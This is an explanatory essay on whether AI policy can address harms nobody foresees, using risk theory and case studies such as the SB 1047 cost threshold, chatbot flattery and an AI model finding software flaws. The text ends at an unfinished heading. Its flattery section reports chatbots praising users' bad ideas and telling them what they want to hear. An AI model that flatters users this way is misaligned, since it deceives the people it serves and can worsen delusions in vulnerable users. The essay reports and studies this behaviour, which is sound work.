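# Can Policymakers Address Risks from AI That Nobody Can Foresee?

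## What is an unknown unknown, and what would it mean to address one?

In policy debates, an unknown unknown is a harm that decision-makers have not conceived of. The idea comes up often in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Governments are writing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but nobody fully knows what those models will do once millions of people use them. Some critics argue that a policy needs a target, so governments should leave unimagined dangers alone and focus on harms that people have already seen or suspect. Others think some protections work without a target. Part of the disagreement arises because both sides use their words loosely.

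### Rumsfeld's three categories

Engineers were using the phrase "unknown unknown" in the 1950s, according to *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016). Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made it famous at a press briefing on 12 February 2002. A reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, which we know we know, and known unknowns, which we know we do not know. There are also unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and he thought these tended to be the difficult ones. Britain's Plain English Campaign gave him an award for the most nonsensical remark by a public figure, but the distinction is sensible.

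Rumsfeld's use of the distinction is more doubtful. In the transcript, CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter immediately asks whether this is an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld declines to say. Later a reporter objects that the question was whether he knew of any evidence, and that nobody had asked about anything unknowable. The reporters had a point, because someone had just described the danger of a transfer of weapons from Iraq to terrorists, which made it a known unknown. An official who is asked about a named AI danger and responds by citing unknown unknowns makes the same mistake.

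For AI, a known known is a harm that people have observed and understand reasonably well. One example is the loss of privacy when a company builds a facial-recognition database by scraping photographs of people's faces from the internet. Lawmakers could ban this kind of untargeted scraping because they could describe it. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act bans it.

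The usual example of a known unknown is an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from frontier AI, uses this example to show how much remains uncertain even after a danger has been identified, including what the weapon would look like, how an attacker would deploy it, how likely an attempt is, and how large the losses would be. Researchers can at least study these questions. In a 2024 study, RAND, an American research organisation, had teams play hostile groups planning a biological attack, and found that a language model made little difference to what they could do. That result applies to the models of its time, and today's are far more capable. RAND could run the exercise only because someone had already thought of the danger.

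There is no such example for the third category, because anyone who writes down a candidate has conceived of the harm, which makes it a known unknown. Faulkner and colleagues formalize this by defining, for any gap in a person's knowledge, the set of answers that the person has imagined and regards as possible. If she does not know that the gap exists, the set is empty. Every example of an unknown unknown therefore comes from the past, where later knowledge has filled the gap. Early industrialists, for instance, did not consider a global greenhouse effect. So we cannot infer anything from the lack of a current example about how many unknown unknowns there are.

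A person can know about a gap in their knowledge and still fail to imagine what fills it. A minister may ask "what else could go wrong with this model?" and get no useful answer. Faulkner and colleagues would call that an unimagined possibility within a known unknown, and would keep "unknown unknown" for the case where the minister never thinks to ask. In both cases the harm is missing from the government's list of dangers, but the minister who asks knows that her list may be incomplete and can plan for that.

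### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

People often confuse three different conditions, and the American economist Frank Knight provided a way to tell them apart. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) asked when a business could treat its losses as an ordinary cost. He thought it could do so without foreseeing any particular loss, as long as it knew all the possible outcomes and the probability of each.

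When a business knows every possible outcome and the odds of each, it faces risk in Knight's sense. Roulette is an example, and insuring thousands of similar houses against fire comes close. When the business knows the possible outcomes but has no reliable odds, it faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Knight thought this was common in business because many situations are close to unique, so there aren't enough similar cases to work out the odds. When the business doesn't know all the possible outcomes, the condition is called unawareness. Knight barely touched on it. He added, "for completeness", that some occurrences are so "revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to expect them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

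Better odds do not cure unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical book about reasoning with unknown possibilities, give a stylised case from Australia. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and is wondering whether to release a moth that may eat it. Suppose she is 90% confident that it will. In standard decision theory she multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

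Expected value of releasing the moth = 0.9 × (value of cactus eradicated) + 0.1 × (value of cactus thriving and money wasted)

Her probabilities sum to one, as they should, and there is nothing wrong with the arithmetic. But no term in the sum stands for the possibility that the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself. She could spend years refining the 0.9 and the pest would still be missing. (The real moth, released in the 1920s, did its job. Some other species that Australians imported to control pests did not work out so well.)

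The room for unawareness depends partly on the question. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes gave a famous list of matters on which nobody could calculate a probability. Faulkner and colleagues point out that the possible outcomes of most of them are easy to describe. A European war either happens or it doesn't, and the price of copper in twenty years will be some number. The clearest exception is the position of private wealth-holders in 1970, which was vague and distant enough to allow outcomes that nobody in 1937 had thought of. Questions about AI differ in the same way. "Will a terrorist use an AI model to build a biological weapon by 2035?" has two possible answers, and a forecaster can at least try to give each a probability. "What harm will AI do by 2035?" has no fixed set of answers to assign probabilities to.

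Unawareness also differs from thinking something impossible. An American roulette wheel has a 00 pocket and a European wheel does not. A gambler who has never heard of American roulette will not imagine 00 at all, while one who knows both games but wrongly believes the wheel is European will imagine it and rule it out. *Revealed Unawareness* (Schipper, 2009) shows how choices could distinguish the two. The gambler who rules out 00 ignores bets on it but is willing to bet against it. If he has never heard of 00, neither it nor its absence affects his choices. Black swans were thought impossible rather than unimagined, since Europeans had used them as a byword for impossibility from Roman times, before Dutch explorers found some in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century. Officials who have heard of an AI danger and dismissed it need better evidence or better judgment, but if it has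 never occurred to them, somebody first has to think of it.

"Radical uncertainty" causes more trouble than the other terms because writers use it in different senses. Carpenter and colleagues use it to mean unawareness, the condition in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. Kay and King, the economists who popularised the phrase, use it more broadly. Their 2020 book, *Radical Uncertainty*, applies it to any uncertainty that one cannot remove by looking something up or represent with a known probability distribution. This includes the unimaginable, but they emphasise the many cases in which people can speculate and disagree about what may happen but cannot calculate the probabilities. In a talk on the book, also called *Radical Uncertainty*, King says that the idea resembles Rumsfeld's unknown unknowns but "goes much further". His example is COVID-19, and epidemiologists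 had been warning of a new pandemic for decades. So evidence that governments cope badly with radical uncertainty is often evidence about dangers that somebody had named.

Deep uncertainty, a related term, describes situations in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Fry argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty rather than risk, because nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the outcomes are. That is a fair objection to a law that sorts AI systems by level of risk. But experts can be deeply uncertain about a well-known harm, so Fry's argument does not show that nobody has imagined the harms.

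### Unknown to whom, and when?

Whether a risk is an unknown unknown depends on who is considering it and when. Suppose that engineers at a laboratory have watched their new model fail in a rare and dangerous way, and that an academic elsewhere has predicted the same failure in a paper that hardly anyone has read. The failure is close to a known known for the engineers and a known unknown for the academic. For a minister who is drafting the rules and has heard of neither the failure nor the prediction, it is an unknown unknown.

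The same thing happened on a larger scale with climate change. As Steele and Stefánsson recount, scientists discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the climate through the greenhouse effect, but the danger became widely known only in the 1970s. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a workable alternative, and the effect on the climate played no part in the decision. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By that standard, describing a risk in a scientific paper doesn't make a minister aware of it until someone shows her the paper.

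A recent AI example is the danger described in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024). Organisations, including governments, want to use language models to help with planning and strategy. Pilditch argues that mistakes are difficult to spot in such hard problems, so officials come to trust the models too much, relax their oversight and use them more, and the errors compound. Pilditch also found that prospective users knew little about the models' possible shortcomings. Whether or not Pilditch is right about the danger, the paper was published in January 2024, so a minister who had not heard of the danger could have read about it.

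Asking the laboratories will tell a government about some of the harms it has missed, but there will be others that nobody has foreseen. White and Lidskog (2022), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that the risks are hard to comprehend for developers and researchers as well as for outsiders.

### Unforeseen, unforeseeable and merely new

A harm can be unforeseen without being unforeseeable. It is unforeseen if the people concerned did not think of it, and unforeseeable if nobody could have thought of it, however hard they tried, with the evidence and concepts available at the time. The law already relies on a similar distinction. Fry describes the AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to estimate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as of intended use. A provider who never thought about an obvious misuse has not met that duty.

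Steele and Stefánsson say that the line between lacking a concept (no one could have worried about electrons before the late nineteenth century) and simple absent-mindedness is far from sharp. Whether a danger seems foreseeable also depends a lot on how hard people look. A danger that one civil servant would miss in an afternoon may be obvious to a team of specialists with six months and access to the model. So the claim that nobody can foresee a danger needs much stronger evidence than the claim that no official has foreseen it.

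Novelty comes in degrees too. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways of becoming aware of something new. Refinement splits a possibility already on the list into finer versions, while expansion adds one that the list had left out. If criminals find an unexpected way to trick bank customers with a cloned voice, that is a new instance of fraud, and most of what police and banks already do about fraud still applies. A new kind of harm gives them much less to work with because, on Knight's account of knowledge, people get by in the world by sorting things into kinds and expecting similar things to behave alike. But Knight also observed that people group things differently for different purposes. An AI failure might be entirely new to an engineer tracing its cause, even if a doctor treating the casualties sees ordinary burns.

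### Four meanings of "address"

Addressing a harm can mean preventing it, limiting its damage, noticing it early or recovering from it. Each requires different knowledge, so policymakers may be able to do some of these but not others for AI risks that nobody can foresee.

Preventing a harm entirely usually requires the most knowledge, because a regulator has to be able to say what a particular harm is to write a safeguard against it. A cruder kind of prevention, which doesn't require identifying the harm, is to steer activity away from areas with more uncertainty. Knight included this among the ways of dealing with uncertainty. A government that forbids a type of AI system also prevents any unimagined harms the system would have caused, but it gives up the unimagined benefits as well.

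Limiting the damage means making a harmful event less severe when it does happen. Knowing what could break helps with this, while knowing the cause may matter less. A hospital that keeps paper copies of its patients' records will lose less when its computers fail, whether the cause is a flood or an AI agent deleting files.

Noticing a harm early means shortening the time between the first damage and the point when someone able to act understands that something is wrong. A monitoring system that checks only for harms on a list will miss the others, so it matters whether anyone collects and reads the odd reports that fit no category. Officials can choose sensibly where to look. Steele and Stefánsson think people learn to recognise situations in which their awareness is likely to be limited. People can then predict that they will become aware of new possibilities, though not which ones, and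 a new and radical technology is an obvious place to expect this.

Recovery means treating the injured, compensating people for their losses and repairing damage after the event. By then the harm is usually apparent, and the obstacle is more often a shortage of money, staff or legal powers than a failure to imagine the harm. Spreading losses across many people helps regardless of what caused them. For example, Knight considers it better for a hundred people to lose a thousand dollars each than for one person to lose a hundred thousand. But recovery is possible only if enough people and institutions survive to carry it out, so a government that relies on it alone is assuming that every harm it has failed to imagine will be survivable.

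## Why do critics say that policy against unforeseeable AI risks cannot work?

When critics say that policy cannot deal with unforeseeable AI risks, they usually mean that it cannot prevent them. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. A policy against a harm needs a target, meaning a description of the harm that is good enough to design a safeguard around.
2. Nobody can describe an unforeseeable harm in advance, so it provides no target.
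3. Without a target, nobody can design a measure to fit the harm, test it beforehand, or show afterwards that it failed.
4. A measure that nobody can design, test or show to have failed is ineffective.
5. Therefore, policy against unforeseeable AI risks is ineffective.

The harshest critics accuse the policy's supporters of mysticism. They say supporters trust it to protect them from something they cannot describe, and that nothing that happens could change supporters' minds. The academics and policy analysts who publish criticisms are milder, and they don't all make the same objection. Some say that the policy has no target, and some that nobody would learn from its mistakes (no feedback). Others say that unforeseen risks could be used to justify any measure (no limit), or that the effort would do more good elsewhere (opportunity cost). A reader can accept one of these objections and reject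 the rest.

### No target

The Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, makes the argument most bluntly in *We can't regulate if we don't know*, a reply to President Biden's promise of new laws and executive action on AI. It argues that planning means comparing costs with benefits, and that nobody knows either for AI. It concludes that governments should keep the general rules that every civilised society has, such as those against killing, poisoning and libel, and otherwise let people find out what AI is good for by experimenting in the market. The institute granted that AI could write C-grade school essays, but was unsure what else it did better than existing methods. People now know far more about what AI can do and how it goes wrong, so the argument is somewhat weaker, at least for the harms that have appeared since.

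*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) makes a more careful case against relying on risk management for generative AI. Bronwyn Howell studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington and is a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Much AI policy in the EU and the US is based on risk management, in which firms list what could go wrong, estimate the chances and put controls in place. Howell thinks this probably works for older AI, which engineers built with mathematical precision. But generative AI tends to adapt constantly and vary endlessly, and people use it inside social systems that nobody fully understands either. Risk management starts from known outcomes, so it cannot prevent harm from outcomes that nobody could know in advance.

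In *Regulating AI*, an interview for AEI, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) discuss why new medicines are easier to regulate than AI. The people at risk from a new drug are the people who take it, and trials show roughly what dose is unsafe. An AI developer may not know who will build on its model or what they will use it for, especially if the model is open source.

Howell's conclusion applies only to preventing harm. She accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns about generative AI, and she wants rules for particular uses and better ways to remedy harm afterwards, perhaps through insurance. Recovering from a harm is one way of addressing it, so she would not accept the fifth line of the argument as it stands.

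Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, objects to acting too early. In September 2025 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses. He makes an exception for well-defined threats, such as the threat quantum computers pose to encryption. There is good mathematical reason to think they could break today's encryption, so the US government has set standards for encryption that could withstand them, and Apple already uses such encryption in iMessage. Ball would also act early on biosecurity and cybersecurity, although those threats are more diffuse.

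Ball's example of a problem that is still too poorly defined to regulate is continual learning, the ability of an AI system to pick up new skills after its release. Developers might achieve this by giving a model an enormous working memory, in which case Ball thinks the rules would not have to change much. Or they might let the model rewrite its own internal settings during use, which would create quite different risks. He doesn't want rules to assume either method, because regulation tends to lock a country into its first approach.

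Ball treats uncertainty about what a policy should guard against as a matter of degree, and mostly as a reason to wait. He changes his mind as threats become clearer. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, partly because he was not confident about the exact nature of those risks. Within about a month of the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Ball saw how quickly capabilities were about to rise. That was one of his reasons for supporting the bill's successor, SB 53, in 2025.

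Even a known danger may be hard to define in a rule. Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether that would include using a coding agent to improve a lab's training software, or having the agent run experiments and pick the best results. Without an enforceable definition, Lorica isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. Better drafting might solve that problem because the danger is a known unknown, but it can't define a harm that nobody has thought of.

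### No feedback

Critics say it is hard to tell whether a policy against unforeseen dangers works. Suppose a government tries to protect the public from such dangers by making companies get a licence before they train a large model, and five years pass without a disaster. Supporters say the licences worked, opponents say there was never any danger, and the record is consistent with both claims. If a disaster does happen, supporters can say that it would have been worse without the licences, or that the licences should have been stricter. A targeted measure, designed against a single named harm, is easier to check. For example, if a law is supposed to stop fraud with cloned voices, the police can count the frauds.

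Pethokoukis and Howell worry that passing an AI act could give lawmakers a false sense of security without fixing anything. Howell adds that politicians feel pressure to be seen doing something even when they don't know what to do.

AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) cites Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-powered vehicle. This limited the vehicle to walking pace. Lawmakers were used to horses, and the article argues that they were guarding against bolting, which an engine was much less likely to do. The public got used to the flag, so when Parliament repealed the law in 1896, people had no idea how fast vehicles could go and did not get out of the way in time. This would be a good example of a safeguard that stopped people from learning, but the article gives no casualty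 figures to show that the flag made things worse.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future*, a law review article, that restrictions also hinder learning because they turn a guess into a rule and punish anyone who departs from it. People then stop running the experiments that might show the guess was wrong. For example, if a law against political deepfakes scares someone out of making a good parody, nobody can count that loss because the parody never exists.

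### No limit

Governments normally decide how strict a safeguard should be based on the size of the harm it is meant to prevent. An unforeseen harm has no known size, so it could seem to justify anything from a reporting form to a ban on computers.

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) object that the strictest version of the precautionary principle would forbid transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) for the foreseeable future. That version forbids any activity that might endanger the public unless its backers can prove it safe, and every revolutionary technology carries some risk.

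The Adam Smith Institute argues that politicians' ignorance is the best reason to do nothing, and complains that they treat it as an excuse to intervene. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a post on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, is more moderate. It accepts that AI is risky, and asks whether a proposed fix acts where the risk arises or just hands policymakers "a very large hammer".

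### Opportunity cost

Critics argue that governments and companies could put the time and money spent on unforeseeable risks to better use, but they disagree about what that use is. Howell and Dickinson are mostly concerned about lost innovation. Howell says that firms have to keep records on all sorts of scenarios just because someone thought of them, and that scientists will end up following the regulators' agenda instead of their own. She calls the overhead massive but gives no figure. Some opponents of SB 1047 objected instead that such bills steered American policy towards speculative threats and away from the harms that AI was already causing. The first group wants less regulation, while the second wants regulation of something else. Both have to show that the time and money would otherwise have gone where they want it.

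Howell sees little harm in waiting. She teaches decision-making under uncertainty and says the usual advice is to wait for more information and keep tools ready in case of disaster. In Pethokoukis and Howell, she points out that researchers at Stanford counted only 123 incidents of AI causing harm in 2023, a tiny fraction of all uses. But the models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, and a low count of reported incidents isn't much evidence about rare disasters.

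### Hayek and complex systems

Critics who try to explain why governments can't foresee what is coming often cite Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist who argued against central planning. His best-known point is that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people.

Dickinson applies this to AI. To regulate self-driving cars well, lawmakers would need to understand sensors and software, local roads and weather, how people in each town behave in traffic, and how much risk each person would accept for convenience. Nobody has all of this knowledge, and some of it doesn't exist until somebody has to choose. Dickinson, for example, did not know how much fire insurance was right for a new house until it was time to buy some. Even the science can stay unsettled. After at least a century of interest, researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good for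 people, so Dickinson asks what hope there is of writing wise laws about generative AI.

In a 1964 essay, Hayek made the stronger claim that in a sufficiently complex system, it is impossible to understand why events happened as they did or to predict what will happen next. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes how Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, builds on this claim in asking whether AI could help governments plan. His evidence includes a contest in which 160 teams of researchers used machine learning and years of data to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents, and their models did only slightly better than chance. Critics can make the same point about governments trying to predict the effects of AI.

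This is good evidence that people's lives are hard to predict, but it doesn't quite apply to unforeseeable harms. The teams knew which outcomes they were trying to predict, so they faced uncertainty rather than unawareness. Sunstein also concedes that a powerful AI with rich enough data might give an accurate range of probabilities for an outcome, even in a complex system. Such a range is often enough for policy. For example, a city can plan for evictions without knowing which families will lose their homes.

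Dickinson argues that legislators presumed too much knowledge when they wrote laws on things like deepfakes, manipulative website design and data sharing, which people had already noticed. If those laws fail because knowledge is scattered, then so would much of what is proposed by critics who would rather concentrate on known harms. Dickinson accepts this, and would rely on the old general law of fraud, contract and negligence, which judges can adapt to new cases.

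### The Audio Home Recording Act

Critics also point to past laws that failed because legislators guessed wrong about where a technology was going. Winter and Bullock cite America's Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which they say the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight.

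People had long copied music onto cassettes, but each copy of a copy sounded worse than the last. In 1987 Sony introduced digital audio tape, which removed that limit and alarmed the record industry. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) recounts Congress's compromise. Makers and importers of digital recorders had to pay 2% of each device's price, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, into a fund for musicians, publishers and record companies. Each recorder had to contain a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. In return, people could record music for private use without fear of a lawsuit.

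Digital audio tape never caught on. People copied music on computers instead, and the Act did not cover computers. It applied only to devices whose recording function was mainly for copying music, and its definition of a musical recording left out any object that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive. The record industry went to court over the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, and lost on appeal in 1999. The royalty fund had over $5 million in 2000, but it was empty by 2015.

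Congress was worried about home copying of digital music, a danger that the record companies had already described, so the Act is a poor example of a policy without a target. Its forecast was bad because Congress aimed at one kind of machine. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that a less restrictive definition might have covered the Rio and eventually the iPod.

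The problem was also probably foreseeable. According to Authors Alliance, any technologist could have told Congress in 1992 that digital music would not stay on music equipment. The appeal court's opinion in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* suggests that Congress knew (O'Scannlain, 1999). The lower court had warned that exempting computers would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, since anyone could pass music through a hard drive. Judge O'Scannlain replied that this might be true, but the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". A Senate report on the bill had noted that computers could record music but still left them out.

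The Rio's maker said the exemption was part of a bargain, and that the computer industry would have fought the bill without it. It supported this with a sworn statement from someone who took part in the negotiations. In *Everything You Want*, Bambauer (2024) treats the Act as legislative capture, in which special interests write their own rules. If that is right, the Act failed at least as much because of politics as because of ignorance.

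One law would be weak evidence, but there are other examples. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes America's export controls on supercomputers, which in 1991 covered any machine that could exceed 195 million operations a second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials kept raising the limit, which reached 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then engineers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but controls of this kind stayed in force until 2006. In 2011 Nevada defined driverless cars so broadly that its new law covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. Ball expects similar failures from laws that single out AI models by the amount of computing used to train them.

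These cases are a decent argument against detailed rules for a technology that is changing quickly. They don't show how often such rules fail, because the article picks out failures and, as its authors say, makes no in-depth comparison with laws on other subjects. Some laws have also succeeded. Authors Alliance marvels at how well the Copyright Act of 1976, which Congress passed after decades of consulting experts, anticipated later technology. Winter and Bullock want governments to hold off on heavy regulation while building the expertise, information and legal powers they may need later, rather than treat the 1992 Act as a reason to do nothing.

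### Which premises are logical and which are factual?

Premise 2 of the numbered argument, that nobody can describe an unforeseeable harm in advance, is true by definition. But the argument matters to AI policy only if a good share of AI's dangers are unforeseeable, which is a factual question that needs evidence.

The claim that a policy needs a target (premise 1) is partly logical and partly empirical. Logically, any policy has to be about something. Whether it has to be about a particular harm depends on the facts, including whether any safeguards have worked against harms their designers never thought of.

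The claim about designing and testing (premise 3) is also partly logical and partly empirical. It is logically impossible to test a safeguard against a harm that nobody can describe, but only experience can show whether people learn anything useful by testing it against other harms.

Premise 4 relies on an inference from what people can show about a measure to whether it works. Whether that inference is valid is a question of logic that no discovery about AI will settle.

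The complaint that such policy has no limit is also mainly about logic, because it depends on whether a rule for acting in ignorance can include a stopping point. Opportunity cost is a factual matter that depends on how much the measures cost and what governments and companies would otherwise have done with the money.

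## Have the surprises from AI so far been unforeseeable?

Edesess (2026), in *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it*, openly makes the critics' factual assumption that people may be unable to envision AI's dangers until they occur, and says this makes government rules hard to imagine. One way to test this assumption is to check whether anyone had described the developments that have already surprised governments before they happened.

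Four recent cases are a cheap Chinese model that undercut a threshold in a California bill, psychological harm from chatbots, an AI model that found thousands of software flaws, and a record theft in which hackers used a company's own AI tool against it. The useful questions about each are who had described the danger in print, what policymakers knew, and whether the danger was new or a known one in a new form.

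A surprise is classed as "foreseen and neglected" if someone had described it well enough to act on and the people in charge did little. It is "foreseen in kind but not in form" if warnings identified the general danger but missed something that mattered for policy, such as its scale or speed. It is "foreseen by nobody found" if no earlier description turns up, though it may still have been foreseeable.

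### DeepSeek and the $100 million threshold

California's frontier AI bill, SB 1047, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model nearly as good as the best American ones. Winter and Bullock point out that DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for R1's base model. If Newsom had signed the bill, its threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, and changing the figure would have required a new bill.

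The $6 million leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, so DeepSeek spent far more than that in total. But it is roughly the right number to compare with the threshold, because the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used in training. (The bill also set a minimum amount of computing power, and DeepSeek's model fell well below that too.)

Researchers had been publishing the trend for years. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a standard image-recognition test had halved about every 16 months since 2012. In March 2024, five months before the bill passed, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the halving took about eight months for language models, with a plausible range of five to 14. Applying that to a $100 million training run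 is easy:

$100 million → $50 million → $25 million → $12.5 million → $6.25 million

Four halvings take 32 months at the central estimate, even if chips never get cheaper. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at a cost of more than $100 million. DeepSeek published its base model 28 months later. The range of estimates was too wide to predict the month, but it was clear that the threshold would let through more capable models every year.

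Policymakers knew about the problem as well. An early draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as those above its computing threshold, which would have dealt with cheap models. Winter and Bullock say that earlier versions had no cost threshold and were easier to update, and that legislators probably added the threshold to reassure startups that the law would affect only very large businesses. Newsom warned in his veto message that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. He was right that the bill left a gap, but DeepSeek's model would have escaped it because it was cheap, not because it was small or specialised.

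This surprise was foreseen and neglected, although it might be fairer to say that legislators accepted the danger in exchange for political support. It also concerned price rather than harm. The case supports the critics' complaint that detailed rules become outdated, but not their claim that nobody can foresee this.

### Flattery and delusion

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It searched for keywords in what the user typed and turned the sentence into a question or a prompt. Someone who complained about his mother might be asked to say more about his family. ELIZA understood nothing, but people confided in it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that even short exposure to such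 a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot started to praise users' bad ideas and encourage their anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. That year newspapers also reported on people who had come to believe, after long conversations with chatbots, that they had made great discoveries or uncovered conspiracies. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. In October it estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is around 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure how much harm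 ChatGPT does.

Weizenbaum noticed how readily people trust a machine that seems to listen. He did not predict that companies would train machines to please users, and a regulator who read his book in 2024 would not have known what to test for.

Later work was more useful. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five AI assistants and found that all five tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Sharma's team found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, so the training can teach a model to flatter. The same year Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, asked in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, and gave examples of such delusions.

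At least one regulator had acted on a similar worry. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people. California did not enact a law on companion chatbots until October 2025.

OpenAI had less excuse than the legislators. It admitted that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release, and that it had released the model even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The harm was already known, although the number of users was new. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a danger that people foresaw and neglected.

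### Thousands of software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering, and wrote many of the programs that could exploit them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first.

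According to the defence think tank RUSI, specialists often needed months or years to find a flaw like this and turn it into a weapon. An exploit for an unknown browser flaw can sell for a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. Automating this work cheaply was a big change.

The idea was not new, though. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest for machines that found and patched software flaws by themselves. The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists "automation of vulnerability discovery" among its scenarios, and describes how criminals could use it to keep a piece of ransomware supplied with dozens of new exploits. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the report.

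Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more definite in May 2025. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* calls it highly likely that the most significant development in AI and cyber security will be AI that helps people find and exploit flaws. That is a good forecast, but the NCSC had in mind skilled attackers who could fine-tune a model or build one for the job. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. A government that watched only for specialised hacking models would have been watching the wrong models. The NCSC also thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. Anthropic's results do not quite refute that, since an attack involves more than finding a flaw and writing an exploit. The NCSC did warn that "technical surprise is likely".

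On the day of the announcement, U.S. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting to make sure they knew of the risk and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television.

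Officials who had known about a danger for years would still have had reason to hurry once they learned that it had arrived, so the hurry does not show that the danger was new to them. Anthropic had been talking to US officials about the model. The public had also had a warning on 26 March, when Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post. In the draft, quoted in SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic said it expected a wave of models that would find and exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

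Edesess wrote about Mythos three weeks after it was announced, but the model is a poor example for his argument. He himself writes that human hackers had already done this kind of work many times, and he cites a 2021 book on the trade in zero-days. He has a better point when he asks how anyone could have written a rule requiring Anthropic to share the model only with trusted companies. A duty to warn the government before releasing such a model would have been easier to write, but America had no such duty. Winter and Bullock think that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal.

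The general danger behind this surprise was foreseen, but the form it took was not. The British government had studied the danger closely and still expected it to emerge more gradually and among more specialised users. That counts against calling the surprise "neglected", though one could argue for the label because the general danger had been in print for eight years.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

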